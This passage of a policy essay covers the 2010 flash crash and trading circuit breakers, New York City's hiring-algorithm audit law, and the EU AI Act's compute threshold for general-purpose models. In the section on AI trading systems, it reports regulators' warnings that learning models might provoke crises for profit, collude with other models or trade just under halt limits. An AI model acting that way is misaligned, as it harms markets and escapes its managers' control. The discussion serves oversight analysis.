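Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before it. They classed 16 of the more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders. Together, these 16 accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts. Even with slower intermediaries included, the total stayed within 6,000, far too little to absorb an order for 75,000. The statistical relationship between the 16 accounts' purchases and price movements was much the same during the fall as on the previous days. An official who had studied these firms from Monday to Wednesday could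 have correctly forecast how they would trade on Thursday and still have failed to predict the crash.

That finding supports the official account but is not independent of it, because several of the researchers had worked for the CFTC and the joint report drew on an early version of their analysis. Many people criticised the report's emphasis on one sale, and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange contested it, according to Fortune (2016). A third paper, Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash*, points to a different weakness. Traders normally keep prices in Chicago and New York in line by buying in the cheaper market and selling in the more expensive one. Menkveld and Yueshen found suggestive evidence that this trading broke down, which left the fund selling only to buyers in Chicago.

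In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, the CFTC (2015) announced charges against Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked partly from his home in west London. It accused him of spoofing, which means misleading others about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. One of his programs typically placed five large sell orders slightly above the market price. Whenever the price moved, the program moved the orders too, usually within half a second, so they were hardly ever filled. He used it for more than four hours on 6 May 2010. The program changed its orders over 81,000 times and sold 81 contracts, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). The orders made up between 20 and 29 per cent of the sell side of the order book before he cancelled them at 2:40 p.m.

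Sarao admitted in a civil settlement that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders, which the CFTC linked to the crash. His criminal conviction does not establish what caused the crash. The Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016) covers a general count of fraud between 2009 and 2014 and one count of spoofing, for orders he placed on one morning in March 2014. *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020), in the Los Angeles Times, reports that a judge gave him a year of home detention in January 2020, a light sentence that reflected his help in catching other market cheats.

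Aldrich and colleagues think it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. Using records of every order, accurate to the millisecond, they found that large orders some distance from the market price had little or no effect on later prices. They could not rule out that other firms' programs were monitoring for such orders and withdrew because of them. Even if that happened, they argue, no one, including Sarao, could have foreseen the result. The plea agreement also supports their view, because it shows that Sarao had used the same program on 4 and 5 May, when the market did not crash. His orders were clearly not enough to cause a crash by themselves, though they may have contributed to one on a day when the market was already weak.

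Several of these accounts can be true at once. The fund's sale, the shortage of buyers and the break between the Chicago and New York markets may all have been necessary for the crash, but nobody can test this by repeating the afternoon without one of them.

### What it took to reconstruct a few minutes

The agencies published preliminary findings 12 days after the crash (SEC, 2010) and the full report on 30 September, after 147 days (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*). Neither document named Sarao.

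Part of the problem was that exchanges and brokers kept their own records, and the SEC had no single database linking orders to the customers behind them. In 2012 it ordered the industry to build one, the Consolidated Audit Trail, which tracks every order from placement to execution or cancellation. Brokers began reporting to it only in 2020. It covers shares and options but not futures, so investigators would still have to combine two sets of records to reconstruct a crash that started in E-mini futures.

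The audit trail has also become harder to defend politically because of its cost and how much it records about private investors. In 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report individual customers' names, addresses and birth years, and a federal appeals court struck down the arrangement for funding the audit trail.

### Price bands, and the morning of 24 August 2015

The SEC changed the rules without waiting for agreement on the cause. From June 2010, exchanges halted trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10 per cent within five minutes, and in November the SEC banned stub quotes. But these halts began only after someone had traded at a bad price. In 2012 the SEC approved a replacement, Limit Up-Limit Down, which blocks such trades and started as a pilot in 2013.

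The LULD Plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report* describes how it works. Computers calculate a reference price, R, from the previous five minutes of trading and prevent trades outside the band

R × (1 − b) to R × (1 + b).

Most shares in large companies can trade only within 5 per cent of a reference price, and most other shares within 10 per cent. With a reference price of $40 and a 5 per cent band, a share can trade only between $38 and $42, so it could not sell for one cent. If the share cannot trade within its band for 15 seconds, the exchange that lists it halts trading in it for five minutes.

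The first severe test of the safeguards came on Monday 24 August 2015, after a weekend of worry about China's economy. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprints the main figures from the SEC's research note on that morning. The E-mini futures contract had fallen by its 5 per cent limit before shares opened at 9:30. By 9:45, shares in more than a fifth of S&P 500 companies had fallen at least 10 per cent below Friday's close. Exchanges halted trading 1,278 times, and 1,058 of those halts were in 327 exchange-traded funds and similar products, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. The other four-fifths of such products had no halts.

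Market makers keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. To do this, they need to know what the shares are worth and be able to trade them. On 24 August 2015, they had no current price for shares that were halted or had not yet opened on their home exchange. The New York Stock Exchange, which opened some shares partly by hand, had opened only 38 per cent of its S&P 500 companies by 9:35. Many market makers withdrew, and the number of orders waiting near the market price for funds was more than 90 per cent below normal.

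Missing share prices cannot be the whole explanation, however. Nadig, an analyst of such funds, notes in *Key Findings on the SEC’s August 24 Data Dump* (2015) that a large fund tracking the Nasdaq-100 index traded at an equally large discount but held no shares listed on the New York exchange. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, trace the halts in funds to a surge in trading and a withdrawal of buyers and sellers. Funds that usually moved with the S&P 500 were the most likely to be halted. The halts and late openings probably worsened an existing shortage of liquidity.

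Nadig also notes that in 60 per cent of the halts the price was rising from its low, so the safeguard was delaying the recovery. The design of the bands makes this likely. Suppose a fund's shares are worth $100 but fall to $70 in a panic, and the band is 10 per cent. Once the reference price has settled at $70, the fund cannot trade above $77. If the price can rise only to the edge of the new band after each halt, trading must stop at $77, $84.70 and $93.17 before the price can return to $100. Those halts last 15 minutes in total, and during that time market makers have one more price they cannot rely on.

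The bands were also absent in some places where they might have helped. Shares in six of the 41 largest companies fell more than 20 per cent below Friday's close soon after they opened, mostly very quickly, but trading was halted in only one of the six.

The market-wide circuit breaker failed for a different reason. The SEC had lowered its first trigger to a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500. The largest fund tracking that index fell by 7.8 per cent, but the official index fell by only 5.2 per cent. Its publisher used prices from each share's home exchange, and for shares that had not yet opened there it used Friday's closing price, so the index left out much of the fall.

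### Repairs and the test of March 2020

The ICI, the fund industry's trade body, argued that the price bands had worked and that the problem was in reopening trading, because exchanges used different methods to set the first price after a halt. Later amendments addressed this, and the SEC approved one of the main ones in January 2017. According to the fund company Global X, the new rules gave exchanges a standard automated way to reopen shares and removed the periods in which a share could trade without a band. The rules also changed how exchanges chose the first reference price of the day. Previously, if a share had not opened, exchanges used the midpoint between the best buy and sell offers, which could be far from any sensible value on a chaotic morning.

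SEC economists Hughes, Ritter and Zhang (2017) found in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility* that large, short-lived price swings were rarer under the bands than before exchanges had any halts for single shares. They also found some evidence that the bands did better than the simple halts of 2010. Comparing different periods cannot fully separate the effect of a rule from that of calmer markets, but the result is consistent with the bands working. The SEC made the plan permanent in April 2019, with procedures for regular monitoring (Federal Register 2019).

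In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, the market-wide circuit breaker stopped all share trading for 15 minutes on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, each time after a 7 per cent fall. On 16 March the halt came one second after the market opened. An industry working group reported in 2021 that the halts had operated as intended and appeared to have calmed trading. The S&P 500 still closed 12 per cent down on 16 March.

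| Safeguard | What sets it off | What it does | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in E-mini futures | A chain of stop orders would move the price more than 6 points | Stops trading for 5 seconds, then holds an auction | The fall ended on 6 May 2010 |
| Price bands for single shares and funds | Trading cannot continue within a set percentage of the recent price | Blocks trades outside the band, then halts for 5 minutes | 1,278 halts on 24 August 2015, most while prices were rising |
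| Market-wide circuit breaker | The S&P 500 falls 7 per cent in a day (first level) | Halts all shares for 15 minutes | Missed the fall in August 2015; worked four times in March 2020 |

### Acting on a symptom

The futures pause could work from only a price and a list of stop orders, whereas forecasting the 2010 crash would have required the right theory of how thousands of programs would interact. The pause's designers did not have to know whether the cause was Waddell & Reed, Sarao or a break between markets in two cities, which researchers still dispute. Halts are well suited to systems that are tightly coupled in Perrow's sense, because a halt gives people time to step in.

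A trading halt helps only if someone can use the time it provides. In 2010, firms that had withdrawn could check that their prices were real and return, and the auction collected their orders in one place. When investors are selling because of accurate bad news, as in March 2020, a halt can make the selling more orderly but cannot remove the reason for it.

The five-second pause may not have ended the 2010 crash by itself, even though the recovery began shortly after it. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in the main S&P 500 fund arrived later and later during the crash, so firms relying on them saw out-of-date prices. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports were labelled as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. The label may have helped to end the crash by showing traders which prices to ignore, or the pause and the label may both have been necessary.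 The researchers called this finding preliminary.

How well a trading halt works also depends on whether one exchange controls the whole market. All trading in the E-mini takes place on one exchange, so one computer could stop and restart it. American shares trade on many exchanges, and in August 2015 each had its own way of restarting trading after a halt.

People may also change their behaviour because they expect a halt. China introduced a market-wide breaker in January 2016 that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. Because the two thresholds were so close, investors who feared being locked in had a reason to sell as soon as trading resumed. The breaker closed the market twice in its first four days, and the authorities then suspended it.

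Finally, a pause must do less harm than what it interrupts. Most investors can wait five minutes to sell a share, but in New Zealand the harm came from automatically suspending people's benefits.

### Warnings about AI trading systems

The trading programs of 2010 mostly followed rules that people had written, but regulators now also worry about systems that learn their own strategies. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the British financial system, warned that firms using similar models might take similar positions and all sell in a crisis. It also said a model could learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely, or collude with other models without its managers intending it.

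Officials have little data for judging how likely these scenarios are. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the largest economies, reported in October 2025 that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how financial firms use AI. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised British regulators for waiting to see what would happen, and called for stress tests designed around AI.

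Price bands and circuit breakers apply to learning systems without changes because they respond to prices, not to how a program makes decisions. They protect less well against a system that has learned where the limits are and trades just before prices reach them, as frightened Chinese investors did. A stress test could check for this behaviour, and for models that all stop buying at once, if several firms' systems traded with one another in a simulated market. Testing each firm's system alone would miss these problems, just as studying the 16 fastest traders in the first days of May 2010 would not have shown that a crash was coming.

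## New York City's hiring-algorithm law: why few bias audits appeared

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who rely heavily on hiring software to have it audited for bias every year and to publish the results. Whether the law applies depends on how much weight a recruiter gives to a computer's score, which is hard to observe. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) report that by early November 2024 they had found audits for about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. They cite an industry report that more than 98 per cent of those companies use software to track applicants.

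Much of that software falls outside the law, so the gap does not measure law-breaking. Nobody knows how many audits there should have been, so the city cannot tell how wrong it was to forecast that its oversight would work.

### What an employer must do

The law covers jobs based at an office in the city, including remote jobs attached to that office. It applies to early screening as well as final decisions, but not to software that looks for people who have not applied. Before using a covered tool, an employer must have an independent auditor test it for bias and must post a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice of what the tool will assess. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one.

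The audit's main figure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the group selected most often.

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) includes a worked example of the audit calculation. The tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants, or 51.7 per cent, and 170 of 390 Black applicants, or 43.6 per cent. The ratio for Black applicants is 43.6 / 51.7 = 0.84. The auditor repeats the calculation for men and women, and for each combination of sex and race. Some of these groups are small. The tool selects seven of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, a ratio of 0.79, and selecting one more would raise the ratio to 0.90. Auditors may therefore leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data.

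If a tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss bias among the highest scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, the ratio of interview rates is 0.25.

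American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance for employers from the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, confirms that the law requires no action after a bad result, although other laws still prohibit discrimination. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The department relies mainly on complaints and asks people who complain to name the tool and explain the suspected violation, but rejected applicants will seldom know either.

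### How the definition narrowed

The first version of the bill, in 2020, would have regulated the sale of hiring tools. Civil rights groups supported its aim but objected to its wording. In testimony that November, NYCLU (2020), the New York branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, predicted that the bill would "give cover to vendors" and give applicants almost no protection. In a letter published by the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2021), a coalition warned that the bill's definition omitted many popular tools and asked the council to cover any system that assisted a hiring decision.

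The council passed the bill by 38 votes to 4 in November 2021. One critic told Fortune (2021) that changes made before the vote had watered it down. The duty now fell on employers, partly because the city has little power over software companies based elsewhere. The bill covered only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement.

The department then had to define that phrase. Under its final rule of April 2023, a tool counts only if the employer does one of three things:

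- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way

An employer that gives equal weight to a software score and an interview can argue that it is exempt, as long as it never uses the score to overrule anyone. The final rule counted more techniques as machine learning, but that made little difference to employers who could claim exemption because of how they used the score.

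In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) analysed the 46 public comments on the last draft. Software companies and hiring platforms thought the law too broad and burdensome. Civil society groups often asked the department to drop the words "substantially assist", warning that employers would use them to declare themselves exempt. Some of the researchers belonged to groups that had submitted comments, so they were not neutral, but the warning dates from January 2023, before anyone could know the result.

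Laurie Cumbo, the council member who sponsored the bill, wanted to curb unjust hiring practices. To achieve this, the law relied on employers publishing bias audits of their hiring tools. Applicants would then avoid employers with biased tools, employers would press their suppliers for fairer ones, and a market for audits would spread good practice.

### Eighteen audits among 391 employers

Few bias audits appeared under the law. In *NYC AI Audit Law* (September 2023), Fleischer-Black could find results from only five companies. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues searched systematically. They listed employers that had recently hired Cornell University graduates, leading internship providers, and employers they already knew had posted audits. They then removed those with no likely link to the city and drew a random sample of 391 from the rest.

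In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the employers' websites and their pages on two job sites, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers found two more audits by checking the students' results and writing to the employers.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in the city | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
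| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The overall rate of 5 per cent may be too high for employers of this kind, because the researchers put 14 employers whose audits they had found in an earlier search on the list of 511 from which they drew the sample. If all 14 remained on the list, the sample would be expected to include about 11 of them, leaving around seven employers whose audits were newly found.

The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers emailed to applicants. The sample also leaned towards professional jobs.

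An employer with no public audit had not necessarily broken the law. It might not have used such a tool, or might have decided that its tool was exempt. It might not have heard of the law or might still have been looking for an auditor. It might have completed an audit and withheld it, sent its notice to applicants privately, or posted the documents where the students could not find them. Some of these were violations and some were not, but an outsider could not tell which applied, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

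The same count is therefore consistent with very different compliance rates. If 10 per cent of the 391 employers used a covered tool, 39 should have posted audits, and the 18 that did would put compliance at 46 per cent. If 80 per cent used one, the rate would be 6 per cent. Of the 26 employers who replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

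### What auditors saw, and what they published

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. Several said the first obstacle was clients asking whether they needed an audit at all. The next was getting data, because employers usually rent their hiring software and the auditor had to get records from a supplier that had no duty under the law and often resisted. One client had no record of applicants' sex and assumed a 50/50 split because that was roughly the national average. Another interviewee said there were so few rules about choosing data that a dishonest auditor "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

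Auditors also disagreed about their role. Some advised clients on reducing bias and saw no conflict with their independence, while others thought an auditor should only deliver a verdict. Auditors stand to gain from a stricter law, but these complaints are specific and partly reflect badly on auditors themselves.

Some auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues thought the published figures were consistent with this. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule, whereas auditors had said that many tools, perhaps most, violated the rule.

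That comparison is weaker evidence of concealment than it looks. A full audit can report 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and 14 for combinations. If each independently had a nine-in-386 chance of being below 0.8, about 42 per cent of full audits would contain at least one ratio that low. In their larger collection of 116 audits, Gerchick and colleagues found that 53 per cent contained one. An auditor who says that most tools violate the rule may mean only that most have at least one low ratio, which is also true of the published audits. The auditors' direct accounts of clients withholding results are better evidence of concealment than the published ratios.

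In 83 per cent of the published audits, some applicants' race or sex was also unknown. The city's worked example has 250 such applicants. If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected every one, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 170 / 640 and their impact ratio would fall from 0.84 to 0.51. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would be 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues calculated extremes of this kind and found that the true ratio could be below 0.8 for 70 per cent of the ratios they could check. When they assumed that applicants with missing data resembled the others, the figure was 28 per cent.

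Even complete data might come from other employers, because the rules let companies that use the same tool pool their records. Some audits used invented test data, including scores from a random-number generator. An employer can meet its duty to publish with such an audit, even though applicants learn nothing about that employer from it.

### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the system ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

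Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies were ones that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had already found to have published audits. The department had therefore checked only employers that accepted that the law applied to them, so it could not find employers that had failed to publish an audit. It also missed most of the possible faults it could have found in the companies it did check. Its staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

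Complaints were not a reliable way to find violations. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 telephone line, 75 per cent of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of the violation. The department received very few real complaints and had not examined why.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. But a shortage of complaints is poor evidence of compliance when most test calls were misrouted. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to route complaints properly, monitor the annual deadline and ask for demonstrations of tools. It declined to study the low number of complaints or to set up a process for finding violations nobody had reported.

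The Comptroller concluded that the law let the department investigate on its own initiative, but that the department rarely did so. Wright and colleagues had thought that the law gave it no such power.

### Why employers could stay silent

Each employer decides whether the law applies to it and does not have to disclose that decision, so an employer with a good reason for exemption looks the same from outside as one that is ignoring the law. Two employers can use identical software and have different duties because one gives the score more weight. Even an inspector with full access to the office would have trouble checking how much weight the score gets. In Virginia's courts, researchers needed years of sentencing records to estimate how much judges relied on a risk score.

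Publishing also carries a risk. A low impact ratio can help a rejected applicant sue, or prompt an investigation by the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which would not normally see such figures without a complaint. The employer has to weigh that risk, plus the cost of the audit, against

expected fine = chance of detection × size of fine.

At $1,500 a day, one violation lasting a year could cost $547,500. If the chance of detection is 1 per cent, the expected fine is $5,475. Wright and colleagues argue that employers fear federal action and private lawsuits because they can cost much more than the city's fines. However, the first federal settlement over algorithmic hiring, in 2023, was for $365,000, less than the city's theoretical maximum for a year. The low chance of detection probably gives employers more reason not to publish an audit than the size of the fine does.

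Hayek's point about dispersed knowledge explains why the city could not see how each employer used its software, but not why officials wrote a rule that depended on that knowledge after commenters had told them how employers would respond.

### Can the law be repaired?

One auditor whom Groves and colleagues interviewed called the law "the first pancake", which always comes out badly but has to come before the others. Some evidence supports this defence. By late 2024, at least 11 firms had produced audits. Some clients had begun to document their systems and discuss who should have a say in using them, and auditors were helping others prepare for the EU's AI rules. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to help by making employers consider whether they need these tools. That may not reduce discrimination, since an employer that drops its software goes back to human reviewers,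 whose bias it does not have to measure.

Gerchick and colleagues propose covering any system that gives applicants a score or ranking, however the recruiter uses it. Employers would then have much less room to exempt themselves, because an inspector can see whether software produces a ranking. But the law would also cover tools that recruiters barely look at, which industry had objected to. A public register of audits would cost less and would at least let the city count them. Gerchick and colleagues also want employers to keep old audits online, because they found that some had replaced last year's report with the new one at the same web address.

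The city has moved slowly. New York City Council's *Introduction 1003* (2024) proposed a working group to review enforcement and suggest passing criteria for hiring tools, but the bill lapsed when the 2024–2025 session ended. A law passed since then, in the Council's *Local Laws of the City of New York for the Year 2026* (2026), orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. Illinois has gone further by amending its Human Rights Act, which since 1 January 2026 has required notice and prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

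## The EU AI Act and general-purpose models: rules written before the technology arrived

New York City's hiring law depended on how recruiters used a score. In April 2021 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed a similar approach to AI across the whole economy, with rules that depended on what each system was for. The proposal became the AI Act, which the EU published in July 2024. During the negotiations, companies began selling models with no particular purpose, and lawmakers had to add a separate chapter for them. Two years after publishing the Act, they amended it, largely because the technical standards and national authorities it relied on were not ready.

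### Sorting AI by intended use

The proposal distinguished unacceptable, high and limited risks, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). It would ban a few practices outright, such as social scoring by public authorities. Companies could sell high-risk systems if they met requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. For limited-risk systems such as chatbots, companies would mainly have to tell people they were dealing with a machine.

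A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, essential services, policing and the courts. Classification depends on the system's "intended purpose", the use that its provider (usually the company that developed it) describes in the instructions and sales material.

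Sorting by use lets officials treat the same face-matching software differently when it unlocks a phone and when it picks a suspect out of a crowd, without understanding how the software works. But they have to list the dangerous uses in advance. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, objects that regulators of new technology "must guess at the pace and path of innovation".

Annex III covers many of the uses that had already gone wrong. It includes software that grades students, decides who gets welfare benefits or ranks job applicants. By April 2021, England had withdrawn its statistical exam grades and the Dutch government had resigned over childcare benefits, so listing these uses required little foresight.

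Robodebt and New Zealand's benefit reviews would probably fall outside the final Act, even though welfare is on its list of high-risk uses. The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The 2021 proposal had a wider definition that included logic-based and statistical methods. As in New York, lawmakers narrowed the scope during negotiations, leaving out a kind of software that had already caused serious harm.

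The final Act also lets a provider conclude that a system on the list is not high-risk, for example because it does not materially influence decisions. Checking this from outside will be as hard as it was for New York to check how much weight employers gave a score. Unlike New York, however, EU officials can count the providers that claimed the exemption, because providers must register these systems in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, shortened the registration form but kept this requirement. Providers must also document their reasoning before they sell the system, and national authorities can ask to see it.

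### Models without an intended use

A general-purpose model can summarise a report, write software or screen job applications, so its developer's description is little help in predicting the harm it may cause. Paz points out that a model that looks low-risk in isolation may still produce high-risk outcomes as part of a larger decision process.

Under the 2021 scheme, a small company that built a hiring tool on another company's language model would have been the provider of a high-risk system. It would have had to document the data behind the tool, but only the model's developer would have known what that data was. The developer would have had no duty to share the information, because its own product had no listed purpose.

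The technology had partly arrived before the rules were proposed. OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, ten months before the Commission's proposal. In November 2021 Slovenia, which was then chairing the talks among member states, suggested a clause that would have exempted general-purpose AI systems unless someone gave them a listed purpose. A year later, OpenAI released ChatGPT and millions of people began using a general-purpose model. Before then, lawmakers had evidence that these models existed and did not fit the scheme, but much less evidence of how quickly people would adopt them.

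Parliament proposed specific duties for the models' developers in June 2023. France, Germany and Italy opposed these duties that autumn and preferred codes of conduct. The compromise of December 2023 created two levels of duty.

| Provider of | Duties |
|---|---|
| Any general-purpose model | Keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data |
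| A general-purpose model with systemic risk | All of these, and also test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack |

Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from some of the basic duties unless their models carry systemic risk. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended law, confirms that the rules also apply to providers outside the EU that sell models there. The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later.

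Under this chapter, lawmakers no longer have to list a model's uses. Instead, its developer has to predict what could go wrong. The developer usually knows the model better than any official does, but also earns money from releasing it, so the quality of the prediction depends on whether someone checks it.

### The threshold of 10²⁵ operations

Lawmakers still needed a way to identify the models that deserved the stricter duties. Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. For a typical language model, a common approximation is

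operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens it takes about 1.02 × 10²⁵, just over it.

The threshold is based on a forecast that the models trained with the most computation will be the most capable, and that the most capable will be the most dangerous. The measure is convenient because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. It is also legible in Scott's sense, since officials can record and compare it. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will.

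A presumption is also more flexible than a fixed boundary. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can apply the stricter duties to a smaller model based on other evidence, such as test results or the number of users.

Anthropic published new evidence on the forecast in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outsiders had typically overestimated how much computation the models required. Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

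backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, took this as bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. The figures include the reinforcement learning that follows a model's initial training, so Anthropic was not leaving out a large part of the work. But another participant noted that a statement about "most" models is consistent with the largest ones having used more.

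The figures count more heavily against the 10²⁶ threshold in California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, than against the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Anthropic has not said that any leading model fell below the EU's threshold. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models, and that the company had recommended 10²⁵ since June. He expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals. If he is right, the company was arguing against its own immediate interest, but outsiders cannot check his claim while other developers keep their figures secret.

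A fixed threshold becomes less accurate over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model with abilities that took 10²⁵ operations in one year would take about 1.7 × 10²⁴ a year later and 2.8 × 10²³ after two years, far below the threshold.

However, Kolt and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train AI models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. A developer that used 10²⁴ operations for one model and quadrupled that each year would cross the EU threshold within two years. The threshold can therefore continue to cover the biggest developers while missing smaller ones whose models are as capable as those that worried lawmakers in 2023.

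The Commission can change the threshold, and Article 51 requires it to take account of better algorithms and hardware. Whether it should raise or lower the threshold depends on which models the rules are meant to cover. It would have to lower the threshold as algorithms improve to keep covering models with a given ability, but raise it as spending grows to cover only the few largest. The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which favours raising the threshold. That definition suits some dangers poorly, because a model that can break into a hospital's computers remains just as dangerous when a newer one can do it better.

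Training totals also leave out the computing power a model uses after release. Kolt and colleagues note that developers have obtained new abilities by letting models use more computing power on each question. Two users could therefore get quite different performance from the same model, even though its training total is the same.

### What counts as a foreseeable risk

The stricter duties require developers to assess "systemic risk", which the Act ties to a model's high-impact capabilities. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to people's health, safety, basic rights, public security or society at large. It must also be able to spread at scale through products built on the model.

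Kolt and colleagues argue that this approach largely fails to address the unpredictable, cascading risks of interconnected systems. A developer need not plan for an effect that nobody could reasonably foresee, and by the time the effect is "actual", the harm has begun. Emergent abilities make this worse, because a developer may not know what its model can do until someone tries it.

The criticism is partly right, but it is based on only part of the definition. A risk can also qualify as systemic because of the model's reach, and the requirement that it can spread at scale describes something close to a cascade. A developer who fails to foresee a harm must still test the model, report incidents and keep it secure, because the presumption that triggers these stricter duties depends on the number of operations used to train the model.

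Foreseeability matters more when the Commission asks whether a developer's risk assessment was good enough. A regulator cannot fairly fine a company for missing a risk that no careful person would have found, so some limit of this kind is hard to avoid. Because the risk need only be "reasonably" foreseeable, a developer also cannot defend itself merely by showing that its own staff had not thought of it. The judgment then depends largely on what a careful developer would have tested. If the Commission accepts minimal testing as normal, developers will have a reason not to look for more risks.

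### How officials can revise the rules

The Act provides several ways to update its rules as evidence arrives. The Commission can use a delegated act, a kind of secondary law, to amend Annex III or the 10²⁵ threshold. It can add uses to Annex III only within the eight existing areas, so covering a danger in any other area would require a new law. The Commission must also review each year whether Annex III and the bans need changing.

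The Commission's power to adopt delegated acts lasts for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council, which represents member states, opposes the renewal. A delegated act takes effect only if neither institution objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. This is fairly quick by legislative standards, but the wait comes on top of the months needed to notice a problem and draft a response.

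Kolt and colleagues note that the Act does not specify what evidence would lead the Commission to add a use to the high-risk list in Annex III or remove one. They don't think this is necessarily a defect, because rules that try to anticipate every contingency tend to fail. But it leaves officials free to wait, since no number of complaints or incidents obliges the Commission to amend the list. American stock exchanges, by contrast, must halt trading when a price leaves its band.

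Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. For instance, the Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, and leaves standards bodies to work out how a company can show this. Officials presume that a company following an official standard complies with the corresponding part of the law. This lets engineers update the detail without lawmakers having to amend the Act, but it also means the Act depends on engineers finishing the standards.

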